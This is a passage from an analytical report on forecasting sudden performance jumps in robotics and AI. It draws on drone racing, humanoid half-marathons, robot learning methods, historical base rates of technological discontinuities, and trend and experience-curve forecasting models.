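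Drone racing is a closer comparison because people and computers can fly similar machines. The goal is to fly through a series of gates in the shortest time. Older systems usually planned a path in advance and used a separate controller to follow it. Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such planners assume perfect knowledge of the gates or simplify how the drone behaves. They trained a network that reacted to the gates' positions during flight, and it flew a real drone at up to 60 km/h.

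In June 2022, a drone with a learned controller raced three human champions in Zurich. According to *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), one of the pilots had designed the track, all three had a week to practise, and they could fly either their own drones or ones identical to the computer's. The computer still beat all three, but it had near-exact position data from a motion-capture system and reacted with less delay than a person. The result therefore shows how good the controller was, but it doesn't show how well the drone could have raced using its own sensors.

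Another system, Swift, beat champion-level pilots in 2022, and a paper describing it appeared in Nature in 2023. According to *MonoRace* (2026), Swift was the first autonomous drone to win head-to-head races at that level. It set the fastest time on an indoor track, with peak speeds of about 22 metres per second (79 km/h). Its network controlled thrust and rotation, as a human pilot does.

The drone's peak speed was about a third higher than the 60 km/h that Song and colleagues reached, although the tracks differed. That is a modest gain for more than a year's work. The result looked sudden because people were counting victories over human champions, and going from 2% slower than the champion to 2% faster is enough to turn a loss into a win.

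The next gains involved simpler sensors and less controlled places. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that raced at a professional level in arenas without tracking equipment. In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League held a competition with a $1 million prize pool. The MonoRace system, which used a single camera to view the track, beat the other autonomous entries and three human champions.

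Other teams at the same event were much slower. One that finished on the podium in several categories reached only 43.2 km/h in the main race, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). Song and colleagues' drone had flown faster four years earlier. A forecaster who tracked top speed without checking each drone's equipment might have concluded that the field was getting worse.

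There was some public warning of the 2022 victories, since Song and colleagues had published their work 15 months earlier. *Autonomous Drone Racing*, a survey of the field's methods and competitions, came out in January 2023, after the victories. The journal accounts of the 2022 races came later still, more than a year after the races, so anyone who relied on these accounts would have dated the breakthrough to the wrong year.

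### Motors, cooling and batteries

A robot's running speed is its stride length multiplied by the number of strides per second. Longer legs lengthen the stride, but for robots running with the same gait, speed should rise only with the square root of leg length, so legs 20% longer should give about 10% more speed. To explain the whole threefold gain in the half-marathon, Lightning's legs would have had to be about ten times as long as the 2025 winner's.

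Longer legs are also harder to swing, which is one reason to combine large hip and knee motors with light shins and feet, as Ding described in the leading half-marathon robots. With less weight low on the leg, the motors use less energy to start and stop it at each stride.

Over a long distance, the temperature of a robot's motors matters as much as their strength. The heat produced in a motor's windings rises with the square of the turning force, so twice the force produces four times the heat. The metal can absorb that heat during a ten-second sprint, but in a 50-minute race the robot has to get rid of it as fast as the motors produce it, or slow down. Liquid cooling carries heat from the motors to where air can remove it. If the cooling system removes four times as much heat, the motors can sustain twice the force.

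A forecaster could have seen that liquid cooling was possible in a humanoid, because the physics was familiar and cars and computers commonly use it. It was much harder to know whether a humanoid could carry the extra weight, or which company would get it working first. No one has published a half-marathon time for Lightning with its cooling switched off, which would be the obvious way to test how much the cooling helped.

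Battery economy is easier to measure. A robot's range equals the usable energy in its battery divided by the energy it needs per kilometre. *Learning-based Design and Control for Quadrupedal Robots with Parallel-Elastic Actuators* (2023) compares two versions of a four-legged robot, one with springs working alongside its motors. The springs can hold up part of the robot's weight without using electricity. The researchers walked each version around a 400-metre track at 1 metre per second, using the same battery, until it ran out. The springs increased the range from 2,640 to 3,000 metres, an improvement of 11% after correcting for a small difference in battery charge.

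Raibo2, another four-legged robot, ran a marathon on one charge. Tiangong Ultra used three batteries to run half that distance in 2025, so Raibo2 went six times as far per battery, although the robots and their batteries were very different. Several smaller gains can together produce an improvement of that size because they multiply. For example, seven separate gains of 11% are enough to double a robot's range.

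Finishing a marathon on one charge is also an all-or-nothing result. A robot with a range of 39 km fails, and the same robot with 11% more range just succeeds. Its engineers could predict this by estimating the range from the charge used on a short run. Someone who saw only the list of robots that had completed a marathon would have had no warning.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Most robot foundation models are first trained to imitate people. An operator steers a robot through a task many times, and the network learns to produce similar movements from similar camera images. The robot is seldom faster or more reliable than the demonstrations, and a small mistake can put it in a position that no demonstration covered.

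Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a way to go further by letting the robot learn from its own attempts. They work at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops these models, and call the method RECAP. It repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
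2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps. The predicted number goes up when the robot makes a mistake and falls quickly when it makes unusually good progress.
3. The software uses these predictions to label each action as better or worse than a set standard. It then trains the robot's main network on all the attempts, including the bad ones, with the labels attached. When the robot works, the network receives the "better" label and produces the kind of action that goes with it.

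The company tested RECAP on a two-armed robot. The starting model had already trained on demonstrations of the same tasks and lacked only the new attempts, so comparing against it helps show how much those attempts contributed. RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour when the robot folded varied laundry or made espresso, and it cut failures roughly in half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

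Most of the extra output probably came from speed. Raising the espresso success rate from about 80% to 90% would add only about 12% to cups per hour. With T-shirts and shorts, success was already close to its maximum, yet two rounds of practice raised completions per hour by 50%.

Amin and colleagues also gave the same data to two older learning methods. Neither improved much on the starting model, so the gain depended on both the new attempts and how the network learned from them. In a narrower test, the starting model often folded a shirt with the collar in the wrong place. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot got it right 97% of the time.

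When the robot assembled cardboard boxes, its output fell after the first round of practice, then rose to twice the starting level after the second. Each round included 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. A forecaster who saw only the first round might have concluded that the method didn't work.

These are the company's own figures, and people still had to label the attempts, make corrections and reset the scene. But the tests had fixed time limits and clear definitions of success, and the robot also worked for long periods outside them, once making espresso for 13 hours. In April 2026, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presented the company's next general model.

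Generalist AI, a competitor, claims a larger gain. The company says its GEN-1 model succeeded in 99% of attempts at certain tasks, compared with about 64% for its previous system, and worked up to three times faster (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). By those figures, the failure rate fell from about 36% to 1%. The earlier model, GEN-0, had come out only five months before GEN-1 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

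Generalist AI first trains its GEN-1 model on a large collection of physical interactions that contains no robot data. According to the company's *GEN-1*, the model then needs only about an hour of robot data for each of the reported results to adapt to both the robot and the task. If this works as described, the long and expensive part of the training happens before anyone sees the robot attempt the task, much as it does with a simulator.

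The 99% figure warrants more caution than the RECAP results because the company chose the tasks, ran the tests, and hasn't isolated the effect of any one change. According to The Robot Report, the company also admits that GEN-1 can't do every task and that some jobs need a success rate above 99%. Digital Today reports that GEN-1 assembles a box in about 12.1 seconds. At that speed, a 1% failure rate means one failed box about every 20 minutes.

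Robot foundation models did much worse on independent benchmarks from the same period. The best of 30 models on RoboDojo's simulated tests succeeded in only 8.8% of attempts in July 2026. Both kinds of result can be right, because Generalist AI adapted its model to each task before testing it, whereas the benchmark covered 42 tasks. A company can therefore make a sudden gain on the job it has chosen while general-purpose performance stays low.

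An attentive outsider could have expected gains from practice. Amin and colleagues cite many earlier attempts to improve robots by reinforcement learning, including several in 2025 that used foundation models. But outsiders couldn't know how much a company's robots had already practiced, or how well they were doing, until the company chose to publish.

### More money and more teams

Money and new competitors are easier to see in advance than most technical changes. DARPA announced its larger prize before the 2005 race, and Beijing's organisers knew that many more teams would take part in 2026. But nobody can rerun either race with less money, so it is much harder to measure the effect of investment than the effect of a camera or a spring.

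The chance that a larger field will include an exceptional entrant explains little of either gain. Extra money mainly pays for engineers, prototypes and test time. Stanford's team included people from Volkswagen's electronics laboratory, who modified the vehicle, and from Intel, which supplied the computers. The university researchers could focus on software because their partners already knew how to control a car's throttle and build a reliable computer.

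New entrants can also bring knowledge from another industry. Honor was new to humanoids but had long made smartphones, which pack batteries and electronics into a small case that has to stay cool. That experience may have helped with Lightning's cooling, although Honor's hiring and spending could have mattered just as much. Borrowed technology isn't always used in the final machine. Stanley's radar, for example, came from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, but it went unused.

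Stanford and Honor were newcomers to their races, and they improved the winning results. But established teams also improved so much that each competition would have had a large gain even without the newcomers.

### When one weak component holds back the rest

A popular explanation of sudden gains is that a machine's weakest component limits its performance. Engineers may improve the other components for years with little visible effect. When they fix the weak one, the benefits of all the earlier improvements appear at once.

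The table gives an invented example. Each figure is the speed, in metres per second, that one part of a robot would allow over a half-marathon if nothing else limited the robot. The robot can run only as fast as the lowest figure in the row.

| Year | Motors and control | Battery | Cooling | Robot's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
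| 4 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

For three years the motors and battery improve steadily, but the robot's speed rises by only 0.1 m/s a year because it overheats. In year 4, engineers install liquid cooling and the speed almost triples. The robot reaches this speed 37 years earlier than it would have on a linear trend. If the engineers had installed the same cooling in year 2, the speed would have reached only 4.0 m/s, because the motors were weaker then. The size of the jump depends on how much the other components have already improved.

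The robot's speed jumped in this example because the cooling improved in a single step. If the cooling had improved gradually, as the other components did, the speed would have risen gradually too. The lowest of several smoothly rising figures can't jump, though it can start to rise faster or slower when a different component becomes the weakest. A weakest component can therefore explain a sudden gain only if someone replaces a component all at once, the measurements are far apart, or the score is all-or-nothing.

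Reliability works a little differently, because the failure rates of the components add up. Suppose a driverless car's perception fails 0.4 times per mile and everything else together fails 0.01 times per mile. The car averages 1 ÷ 0.41, or about 2.4 miles between failures. If engineers make perception 100 times as reliable, the average rises to 1 ÷ 0.014, or about 71 miles. If they make everything else 100 times as reliable instead, the average rises only to about 2.5 miles.

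Stanley fits this version well. Its phantom obstacles became 6,300 times rarer in the test data, but the car's overall reliability rose by a much smaller factor, as expected if other faults then became the main cause of failure. Computing power was evidently not its weakest component, since two of its six computers sat idle during the race. The camera didn't improve performance much either. Stanley's planned speed, based on DARPA's limits and the sharpness of the turns, already determined how fast it went on 68% of the course, so seeing farther helped only on part of the rest.

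However, fixing a weak component in one car can't explain why four teams with different vehicles and software finished the 2005 race. Each team would have had to fix its own worst problem within the same 19 months. The first race probably helped by showing where each vehicle failed and giving the teams a deadline. Because only complete runs counted, large but possibly steady gains in reliability then appeared as a jump to five vehicles finishing.

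In drone racing, control was ahead of perception by 2022. The learned controller that beat three champions in Zurich depended on motion capture for its position, and by 2025 MonoRace was beating champions with a single camera. This fits the idea that gains from one component can be held back until another improves. But the change took several years and several intermediate systems, so it looks more gradual than sudden.

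Lightning's speed is harder to explain by better cooling alone. If overheating alone had held back the 2025 robots, they should already have been very fast over short distances, and better cooling should have brought their long-distance speed closer to their sprinting speed. The available figures don't show either pattern. Tiangong Ultra averaged 2.19 m/s in the 2025 half-marathon, 66% of its claimed top speed of 3.3 m/s. Lightning averaged 6.97 m/s in 2026, 65% of the speed Chinese media reported for its 100-metre practice run that August.

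Short-distance and long-distance speed therefore rose by about the same factor. The comparison is rough because it uses two unofficial speeds, one measured four months after Lightning's race. Still, it suggests that motors and control had to improve about as much as cooling did. Ding may well be right that Lightning would have overheated without liquid cooling, but cooling didn't just let humanoids sustain a speed they could already reach.

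The idea of a weakest component does little to explain the battery results. Springs saved energy and the range rose in proportion, with no extra gain from improvements that had been hidden until then. The idea doesn't fit the folding and box-making robots particularly well either, because practice improved their speed and reliability together over successive rounds. Generalist AI hasn't published enough about GEN-1 to show which component had been the weakest.

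The clearest example is from the RoboDojo benchmark, where Gao and colleagues tripled GPT-6 Astra's success rate by giving it better tools, without changing the model. Its ability to decide what to do must therefore have been better than its ability to see and move. A forecaster could have looked for that imbalance beforehand by testing the model with perfect information about the objects' positions, as the drone researchers tested their controller with motion capture.

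## How often has technology progressed in sudden steps?

A forecaster who knows nothing about a robot's motors or software can still use a base rate, which here is how often similar records have jumped in the past. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden gains, which it measures in years of progress at the earlier rate.

### How AI Impacts chose its cases

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly. According to AI Impacts, many came from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or responded to an offer of payment, and others came from searching Google Images for graphs with sudden jumps. The researchers then looked for measures of each technology that had a usable history. They left out many suggestions for lack of data and had not yet fully investigated about fifty.

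The finished collection covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, ship sizes, syphilis deaths and particle accelerator energy.

| Size of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 | 53% |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 | 39% |
| At least 10 years, and robust | 20 | 16 | 42% |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 14 | 12 | 32% |

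One event can break several records, so the 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, and the 14 in the last row came from only ten. Those ten are the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and the ceramic superconductor of 1987.

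Almost half of the 88 discontinuities (43) were moderate in size and not robust. The 2026 humanoid half-marathon would belong with them.

### Two steps and two smooth records

Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when the British airmen Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic in a modified bomber in 1919. The flight took about 16 hours, and Grace puts its average speed at around four times the liners' record. The flight was a discontinuity in the speed of sending a military payload across the ocean, equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

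Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years before they had the range to cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 mph, roughly the record average for a liner in 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it could have flown the roughly 1,600 miles required. When aircraft could fly that far, all 16 years of gains in speed entered the transatlantic record at once. Similarly, the number of finishers in the desert races didn't reflect gains in reliability until vehicles could complete the course.

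Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from around 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump: nuclear weapons used a form of energy that physicists had only recently discovered, a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, and the US government spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, on developing them. A forecaster could not have predicted the jump from earlier trends in explosives, though a physicist who followed research on nuclear fission might have seen the possibility.

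Chess programs and AlexNet, an image-recognition network, are the two cases closest to the software in a modern robot, and neither produced a discontinuity equal to ten years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the most visible jump in chess ratings, around 2007, at a little over five years of progress, and Grace puts it at four.

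Given AlexNet's fame, many people would have expected a larger jump. Penicillin is also famous, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths when it arrived, partly because the previous treatment already worked and its main drawback was that it was much more unpleasant to take. Grace's impression is that famous innovations and discontinuities overlap only loosely, so a forecaster who counts remembered breakthroughs will get a poor estimate of the base rate of discontinuities.

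### Which measures jumped

AI Impacts also sorted the trends by what they measured. Product features are qualities that people value but that aren't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Measures of product performance are close to that purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day. Technical features are basic physical quantities, such as the brightness of a lamp.

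| Type of measure | Trends | With a step of at least 10 years | With a step of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 (81%) | 11 (69%) |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |

A sudden jump may sometimes happen because a builder sacrifices everything else for a single feature. The German gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile. But it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels quickly. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

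None of the six product performance trends had a large step, but six is a small sample. If 39% of all such trends had one, a sample of six would still contain none about one time in twenty. The count of zero also depends on AI Impacts evidently having left two doubtful early cotton gins out of one of the six trends, cotton cleaned per person per day.

If the pattern holds for robots, forecasters should expect more sudden gains in race times and jump heights than in useful work. A humanoid's speed over 21 km is a feature, and Honor could pursue it with a robot that had no hands. The share of taxi trips completed without help is much closer to the purpose of a driverless car, and a company can't raise it by giving up all the car's other abilities.

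### Turning the rate into a forecast

On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were robust discontinuities of at least a hundred years. If p is the chance for each new result and the results are independent, the chance of at least one such step in n results is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trend sets one record a year for ten years, and each record has a 1.4% chance of being a sudden step, the chance of at least one sudden step is 13%. But AI Impacts also gives a rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, which makes the chance over ten years only 1%.

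The two answers differ because the historical data points were often many years apart. Dividing 1.4% by 0.1% suggests a typical gap of about 14 years, and a leap is more likely in 14 years of engineering than in one. For an annual robot race, 13% is probably too high. The yearly rate may be too low, because it includes long periods when little changed. Most of the discontinuities came after 1800, though better records may explain some of that. A few percent per decade seems a reasonable starting estimate for the chance of a robust step equal to a hundred years of earlier progress.

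Smaller steps are more common. AI Impacts found 20 robust discontinuities worth at least ten years of progress, and 14 worth at least a hundred. Scaling up the 1.4% accordingly gives a 2% chance per result, or 18% over ten results. Including steps that were not robust raises this to about 9% per result and 60% over ten. These figures are rough because they assume that every kind of step is spread across the data in the same way, but they show how much the forecast depends on which steps the forecaster counts.

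Trends that already contained a robust large step had a higher rate, 4.9% of data points, but that figure includes the step that put each trend in the group, so it doesn't show that one large step makes another likely. Only two of the 12 trends had a second one. Faster progress after a large step was more common. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a forecaster who has just seen a sudden jump in a robot performance record should expect unusually fast progress for a while rather than another jump of the same size.

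### Why these rates may not fit robots

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so its rates should be higher than those for ordinary trends, and it describes them as a loose upper bound. But the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed discontinuities outside that period, which would lower the rates. Grace also reports that they found many discontinuities where they weren't particularly looking for them, which made her think discontinuities are more common than she had thought.

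None of the cases is a robot or an autonomous vehicle. An upper bound for ships, bridges and explosives holds for robots only if robots progress in a similar way. A robot combines many components, and their separate improvements may average out into smooth progress. But robot competitions are young, with few results and changing rules, which makes jumps in the published record more likely.

The speed of earlier progress matters even more, because AI Impacts measures steps in years. Explosives improved so slowly that a 15% increase in power would have represented a century of progress. In humanoid running, by contrast, the exponential trend from Cassie's 5 km run to the first Beijing half-marathon is so steep that a result a hundred years early would require a robot to run at more than 15 kilometres per second, which is faster than Earth's escape velocity. A large discontinuity on that trend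 is physically impossible, but a moderate one requires only about a 2.7-fold gain in a year. A forecaster who applies the historical rate of hundred-year steps to a fast-moving field may therefore be estimating the chance of an impossible event and ignoring smaller steps that are possible.

AI Impacts discusses self-driving cars in one argument for future discontinuities. A car has to be good enough at every driving task before it can replace a driver, so by then it may be far better than people at some tasks, such as noticing bicycles. Cycling could therefore suddenly become much safer when such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that the same should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, yet large discontinuities are rare, and that new technology seldom replaces people all at once. Waymo's fleet supports the second point because it has grown over years, city by city, so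 any effect on a city's cycling injuries should also build up gradually.

### A sample chosen without looking for steps

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also independently studied the ship records, tried to avoid the selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably hadn't been thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had progressed abruptly, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't.

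Sempere called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the 50 technologies on the list. He guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' test for a robust step of at least a hundred years. That would be about four technologies, or 8%, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. Selection would produce a difference in this direction, though a whole technology is a broader unit than a single trend.

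He also estimated a yearly rate by counting the years from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later, to its first big discontinuity. The average across 11 cases, excluding printing, was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance each year for a technology that has such a discontinuity at all. Multiplying this by a rounded 10% chance that a technology ever has a robust large discontinuity gives about 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure.

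The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on Sempere's guess of one third. The guess has a little support, since AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. But Sempere made the judgements alone, and he suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many steps. He put robotics among the technologies that probably had only small discontinuities. This was a quick impression of a whole field, not based on performance data, so it adds little to a forecast for a particular robot.

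### Choosing the metric afterwards

Any invention can be measured in so many ways that a determined researcher can nearly always find a measure that improved suddenly. So the number of discontinuities found may depend more on how hard the researcher looked than on how often technology progresses in sudden steps.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this by excluding measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and measures designed to contain a jump. It also excluded close copies of measures already known to have jumped. These rules still left many reasonable measures to choose from, and the researchers favoured those that seemed likely to jump. Sempere avoided choosing a measure by judging each technology as a whole, but this meant relying on his own impression.

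A forecaster can avoid the problem by naming the metric before the result is known. If each metric has a 1.4% chance of a robust large step at its next result, there is a 25% chance that at least one of 20 independent metrics will jump. A games event with many robot contests gives journalists plenty of metrics to choose from afterwards.

### Steps that money caused

Several of the historical steps followed a surge of investment. The clearest example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons. The 1919 flight also came after the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, offered a large cash prize. One could object that these steps were sudden because people suddenly decided to spend money. If so, a base rate that includes them would be too high for a field whose funding grows steadily.

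The objection is right about causes, but whether it matters depends on what is being forecast. A forecast of how fast next year's winning robot will run should include steps that money produced, because the robot will be just as fast whatever the cause. Such steps should be left out when estimating how much an extra million dollars will achieve, unless progress is measured against spending instead of time. In some cases, money is also only part of the explanation. The *Daily Mail*'s prize encouraged pilots to try the crossing, but the jump was large because aircraft had already become much faster than ships.

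Forecasters can often see robotics funding in advance, so it can justify departing from the base rate. DARPA's larger prize and Beijing's larger field both made a sudden step more likely than in an average year, but no one has measured how often such steps occur in years when funding surges.

### How common large leaps are in artificial intelligence

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Google DeepMind reviewed the evidence on leaps in general AI systems. They wanted to know whether tests of today's systems could give enough warning about the next ones, and concluded that very large jumps in performance "appear to be rare".

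Part of their case is that researchers in fields that attract a lot of effort divide the work into many smaller problems. If every problem must be solved before the whole system improves, the others soon limit what a breakthrough on one can achieve. If progress on one problem can substitute for progress on another, total progress is the sum of many separate gains, which varies less than any single gain. Researchers also tend to make the easiest large improvements early.

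The rest of the evidence comes from language models. Their average scores across many tasks usually rose smoothly as developers used more computing power for training. Scores on individual tasks were less predictable, but most reported jumps were no larger than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. They describe two, one with arithmetic word problems and one with a test designed to trip up language models. Training in both cases had used roughly ten or more times as much computing power as before.

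This is only partly independent support for a low base rate, because Shah and colleagues cite AI Impacts' historical cases as evidence. They also claim only that AI should improve smoothly relative to computing power, data and research effort. They accept that if those inputs surged, AI could improve very suddenly in calendar time, which is the timescale that matters for predicting the result of an annual robot race.

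They also warn that a new way of using an existing model could produce a larger jump than the studies of model size suggest. In a later example, better tools tripled GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the RoboDojo benchmark.

Other assessments are similar but more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sudden, broad improvements in algorithms are rare and hard to predict by extrapolating past trends, and describes the evidence as highly limited. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares results across many tests, found that progress became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. That is an acceleration rather than a step, so a forecast based on how often steps occur would not have predicted it.

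### What the rate can't predict

A base rate is most useful before a forecaster knows much about a particular machine. It gives equally good reason to doubt a confident claim that a robot's performance is about to leap and to avoid putting the chance at zero. But it doesn't show when a leap will happen. Grace thinks the persistence of one businessman, Cyrus Field, may have changed the arrival of the transatlantic telegraph by years, and no count of past inventions could have shown when his next attempt would succeed.

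A forecaster also can't tell from a base rate which kind of machine will make the next large step. Four of the ten events behind the robust large steps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, where a new kind of vehicle or a cable could overtake ships that had improved for decades. In 1918, a forecaster using AI Impacts' average rate would have given the next record a 1.4% chance of being a large step. A forecaster who also knew how far aircraft could fly would have given it a much higher chance and watched aircraft instead of ships.

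Adding the robot races to the historical sample would bias the estimated rate of sudden jumps upward, since the 2005 desert race and the 2026 half-marathon are well known largely because their results jumped. An unbiased rate for robots would require choosing the competitions before anyone knew the results and counting all of them, including those in which the winner was only slightly better than the year before.

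## What can be forecast from the curve of past performance?

A forecaster who has several past results for one kind of machine can extend the curve, which, unlike a base rate, reflects how fast such machines have been improving. A good method also estimates how far the next result is likely to be from the curve. Researchers test such methods with hindcasts, in which they make a forecast using only the data available at a past date and compare it with what followed. The largest hindcasts cover the costs of ordinary products, which have far longer records than robot competitions do.

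### Exponential trends with random shocks

The simplest method assumes that performance changes by about the same percentage every year, plus a random shock. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large its errors should be. They use logarithms, which turn a constant percentage into a constant step:

ln(value in t years) = ln(last value) + t × average yearly change

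If the record contains n yearly changes with a standard deviation of K, then:

expected squared error ÷ K² = (n − 1) ÷ (n − 3) × (t + t²/n)

The t in the last bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate because a good year raises the starting point for every later year. The t²/n comes from misjudging the average rate, a mistake whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. The first fraction accounts for K being an estimate. Because of this fraction, the expected squared error is finite only if n is at least 4, which takes five yearly results, and Beijing's half-marathon will not have five until 2029.

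Farmer and Lafond tested the method on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on six years of data and for up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because a year of fast progress tended to be followed by another. When they allowed for this correlation, the predicted errors matched the real ones, but they had chosen its strength to produce the match. Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test longer records.

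The test was slightly easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for showing no significant improvement over their full records, which nobody could have known in advance. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. In a smaller test described in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, researchers fitted an exponential trend to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. All the values from the next four years fell within the forecast range.

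A forecast based on only five results has a very wide range. Suppose a robot's record speed in successive years is 1.0, 1.3, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.2 metres per second. The natural logarithm of the speed rises by an average of 0.197 a year, which is growth of about 22%, and the standard deviation of the yearly rises, K, is 0.136.

| Years ahead | Central forecast (m/s) | 95% range (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 to 4.3 |
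| 3 | 4.0 | 1.5 to 10.7 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 1.4 to 25 |

If the sixth result is 7.0 m/s, a threefold gain like the one in Beijing, the formula for years early makes it only about five years early, because the robots were already improving quickly. The forecast gives a result at least that high a chance of about 1 in 250. Nearly all of that chance comes from uncertainty about K, since four changes are too few to show precisely how much results usually vary. If the forecaster knew that K was exactly 0.136, normally distributed shocks would make the chance about 1 in 8 billion. A longer record therefore makes a leap look closer to impossible, even though it contains no evidence about what causes leaps.

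The method also works poorly after a leap. Its average growth rate depends only on the first and last values in the record, so the new result raises forecast growth from 22% to 48% a year, as if a single leap were a lasting acceleration. The 95% range for the following year runs from 2.7 to 40 m/s.

When the record is too short to estimate K, a forecaster could use a typical value. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also more erratic, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For humanoid running between Cassie's 5 km and the first Beijing race, this formula gives a K of about 0.09. With that K, Lightning's 2026 result was more than ten standard deviations above the trend, which has almost no chance of happening under a normal distribution.

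Historical records contain too many large steps for shocks to be normally distributed in every technology. At the typical K for a technology that improves by 10% a year, a result that arrives a hundred years early is about 28 standard deviations above trend, even if 14 years have passed since the last result. Normal shocks would almost never produce such a step, yet 1.4% of the data points in AI Impacts' collection were robust steps of at least that size. AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain steps, but that selection can't explain the difference.

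Farmer and Lafond, however, looked for an excess of very large errors in their own data and found little evidence of one. Both findings can be true, because a product's cost is usually an average over a whole industry's output, which no single machine can change much, but one machine can set a speed record. Some very large errors are also expected when forecasts are based on only five changes, which makes an excess hard to detect. Assuming that shocks are normally distributed may therefore be good enough for forecasting the price of a robot, but quite wrong for forecasting the winning time in a race.

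### Experience curves

Progress may depend on how much of something people have made, rather than on the calendar. In 1936 Wright noticed this pattern in aircraft production, and the relationship became known as Wright's law:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

On an experience curve, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated b for 51 products. For solar panels, b was 0.38, so each doubling cut the price by 23%. The cut was 44% for transistors and 5% for wind turbines.

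Nagy and colleagues compared several such laws in 2013. They concluded, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the simple exponential trend "not far behind". Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better treatment of random shocks. They also found Wright's law only slightly ahead, even though they had given it an advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production.

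The experience curve and the exponential trend forecast almost equally well because cumulative production usually grows exponentially. When it grows at a steady rate, both methods describe the same exponential fall in price. For solar panels, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. Multiplying that by the experience curve's exponent, 0.38, gives a yearly fall of 0.121 in the logarithm of price, the same fall that Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

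Wright's law and a time trend give different forecasts when production surges. If the makers of a product with solar's exponent increased cumulative production tenfold in two years, Wright's law would forecast a 58% fall in cost over that period, while the time trend would continue at its old rate. A forecaster who knows about a new factory can therefore predict some accelerations that a time trend would miss, as long as production causes the improvement. Lower costs also increase sales, so some of the causation may run the other way.

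A forecast for a surge is also much less certain, because it relies on a slope estimated from much smaller changes. In the formula from Lafond and colleagues, the time trend's t²/n term is replaced by the square of future growth in experience divided by the sum of the squares of past yearly growth. Suppose the logarithm of experience has grown by 0.3 a year for five years, and then grows by 1.5 in one year. The expected squared error for that year is five times as large as it would be for another ordinary year.

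Experience curves can also be too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison of forecasting methods for six energy technologies, including expert judgements and both kinds of curve. All the methods tended to forecast slower cost reductions than the industries achieved.

A forecaster would first have to decide what counts as production for robots. The number of humanoids built might help predict their price, but it's less suited to predicting the fastest half-marathon time, since Honor won with a machine built for racing after only a year in the business.
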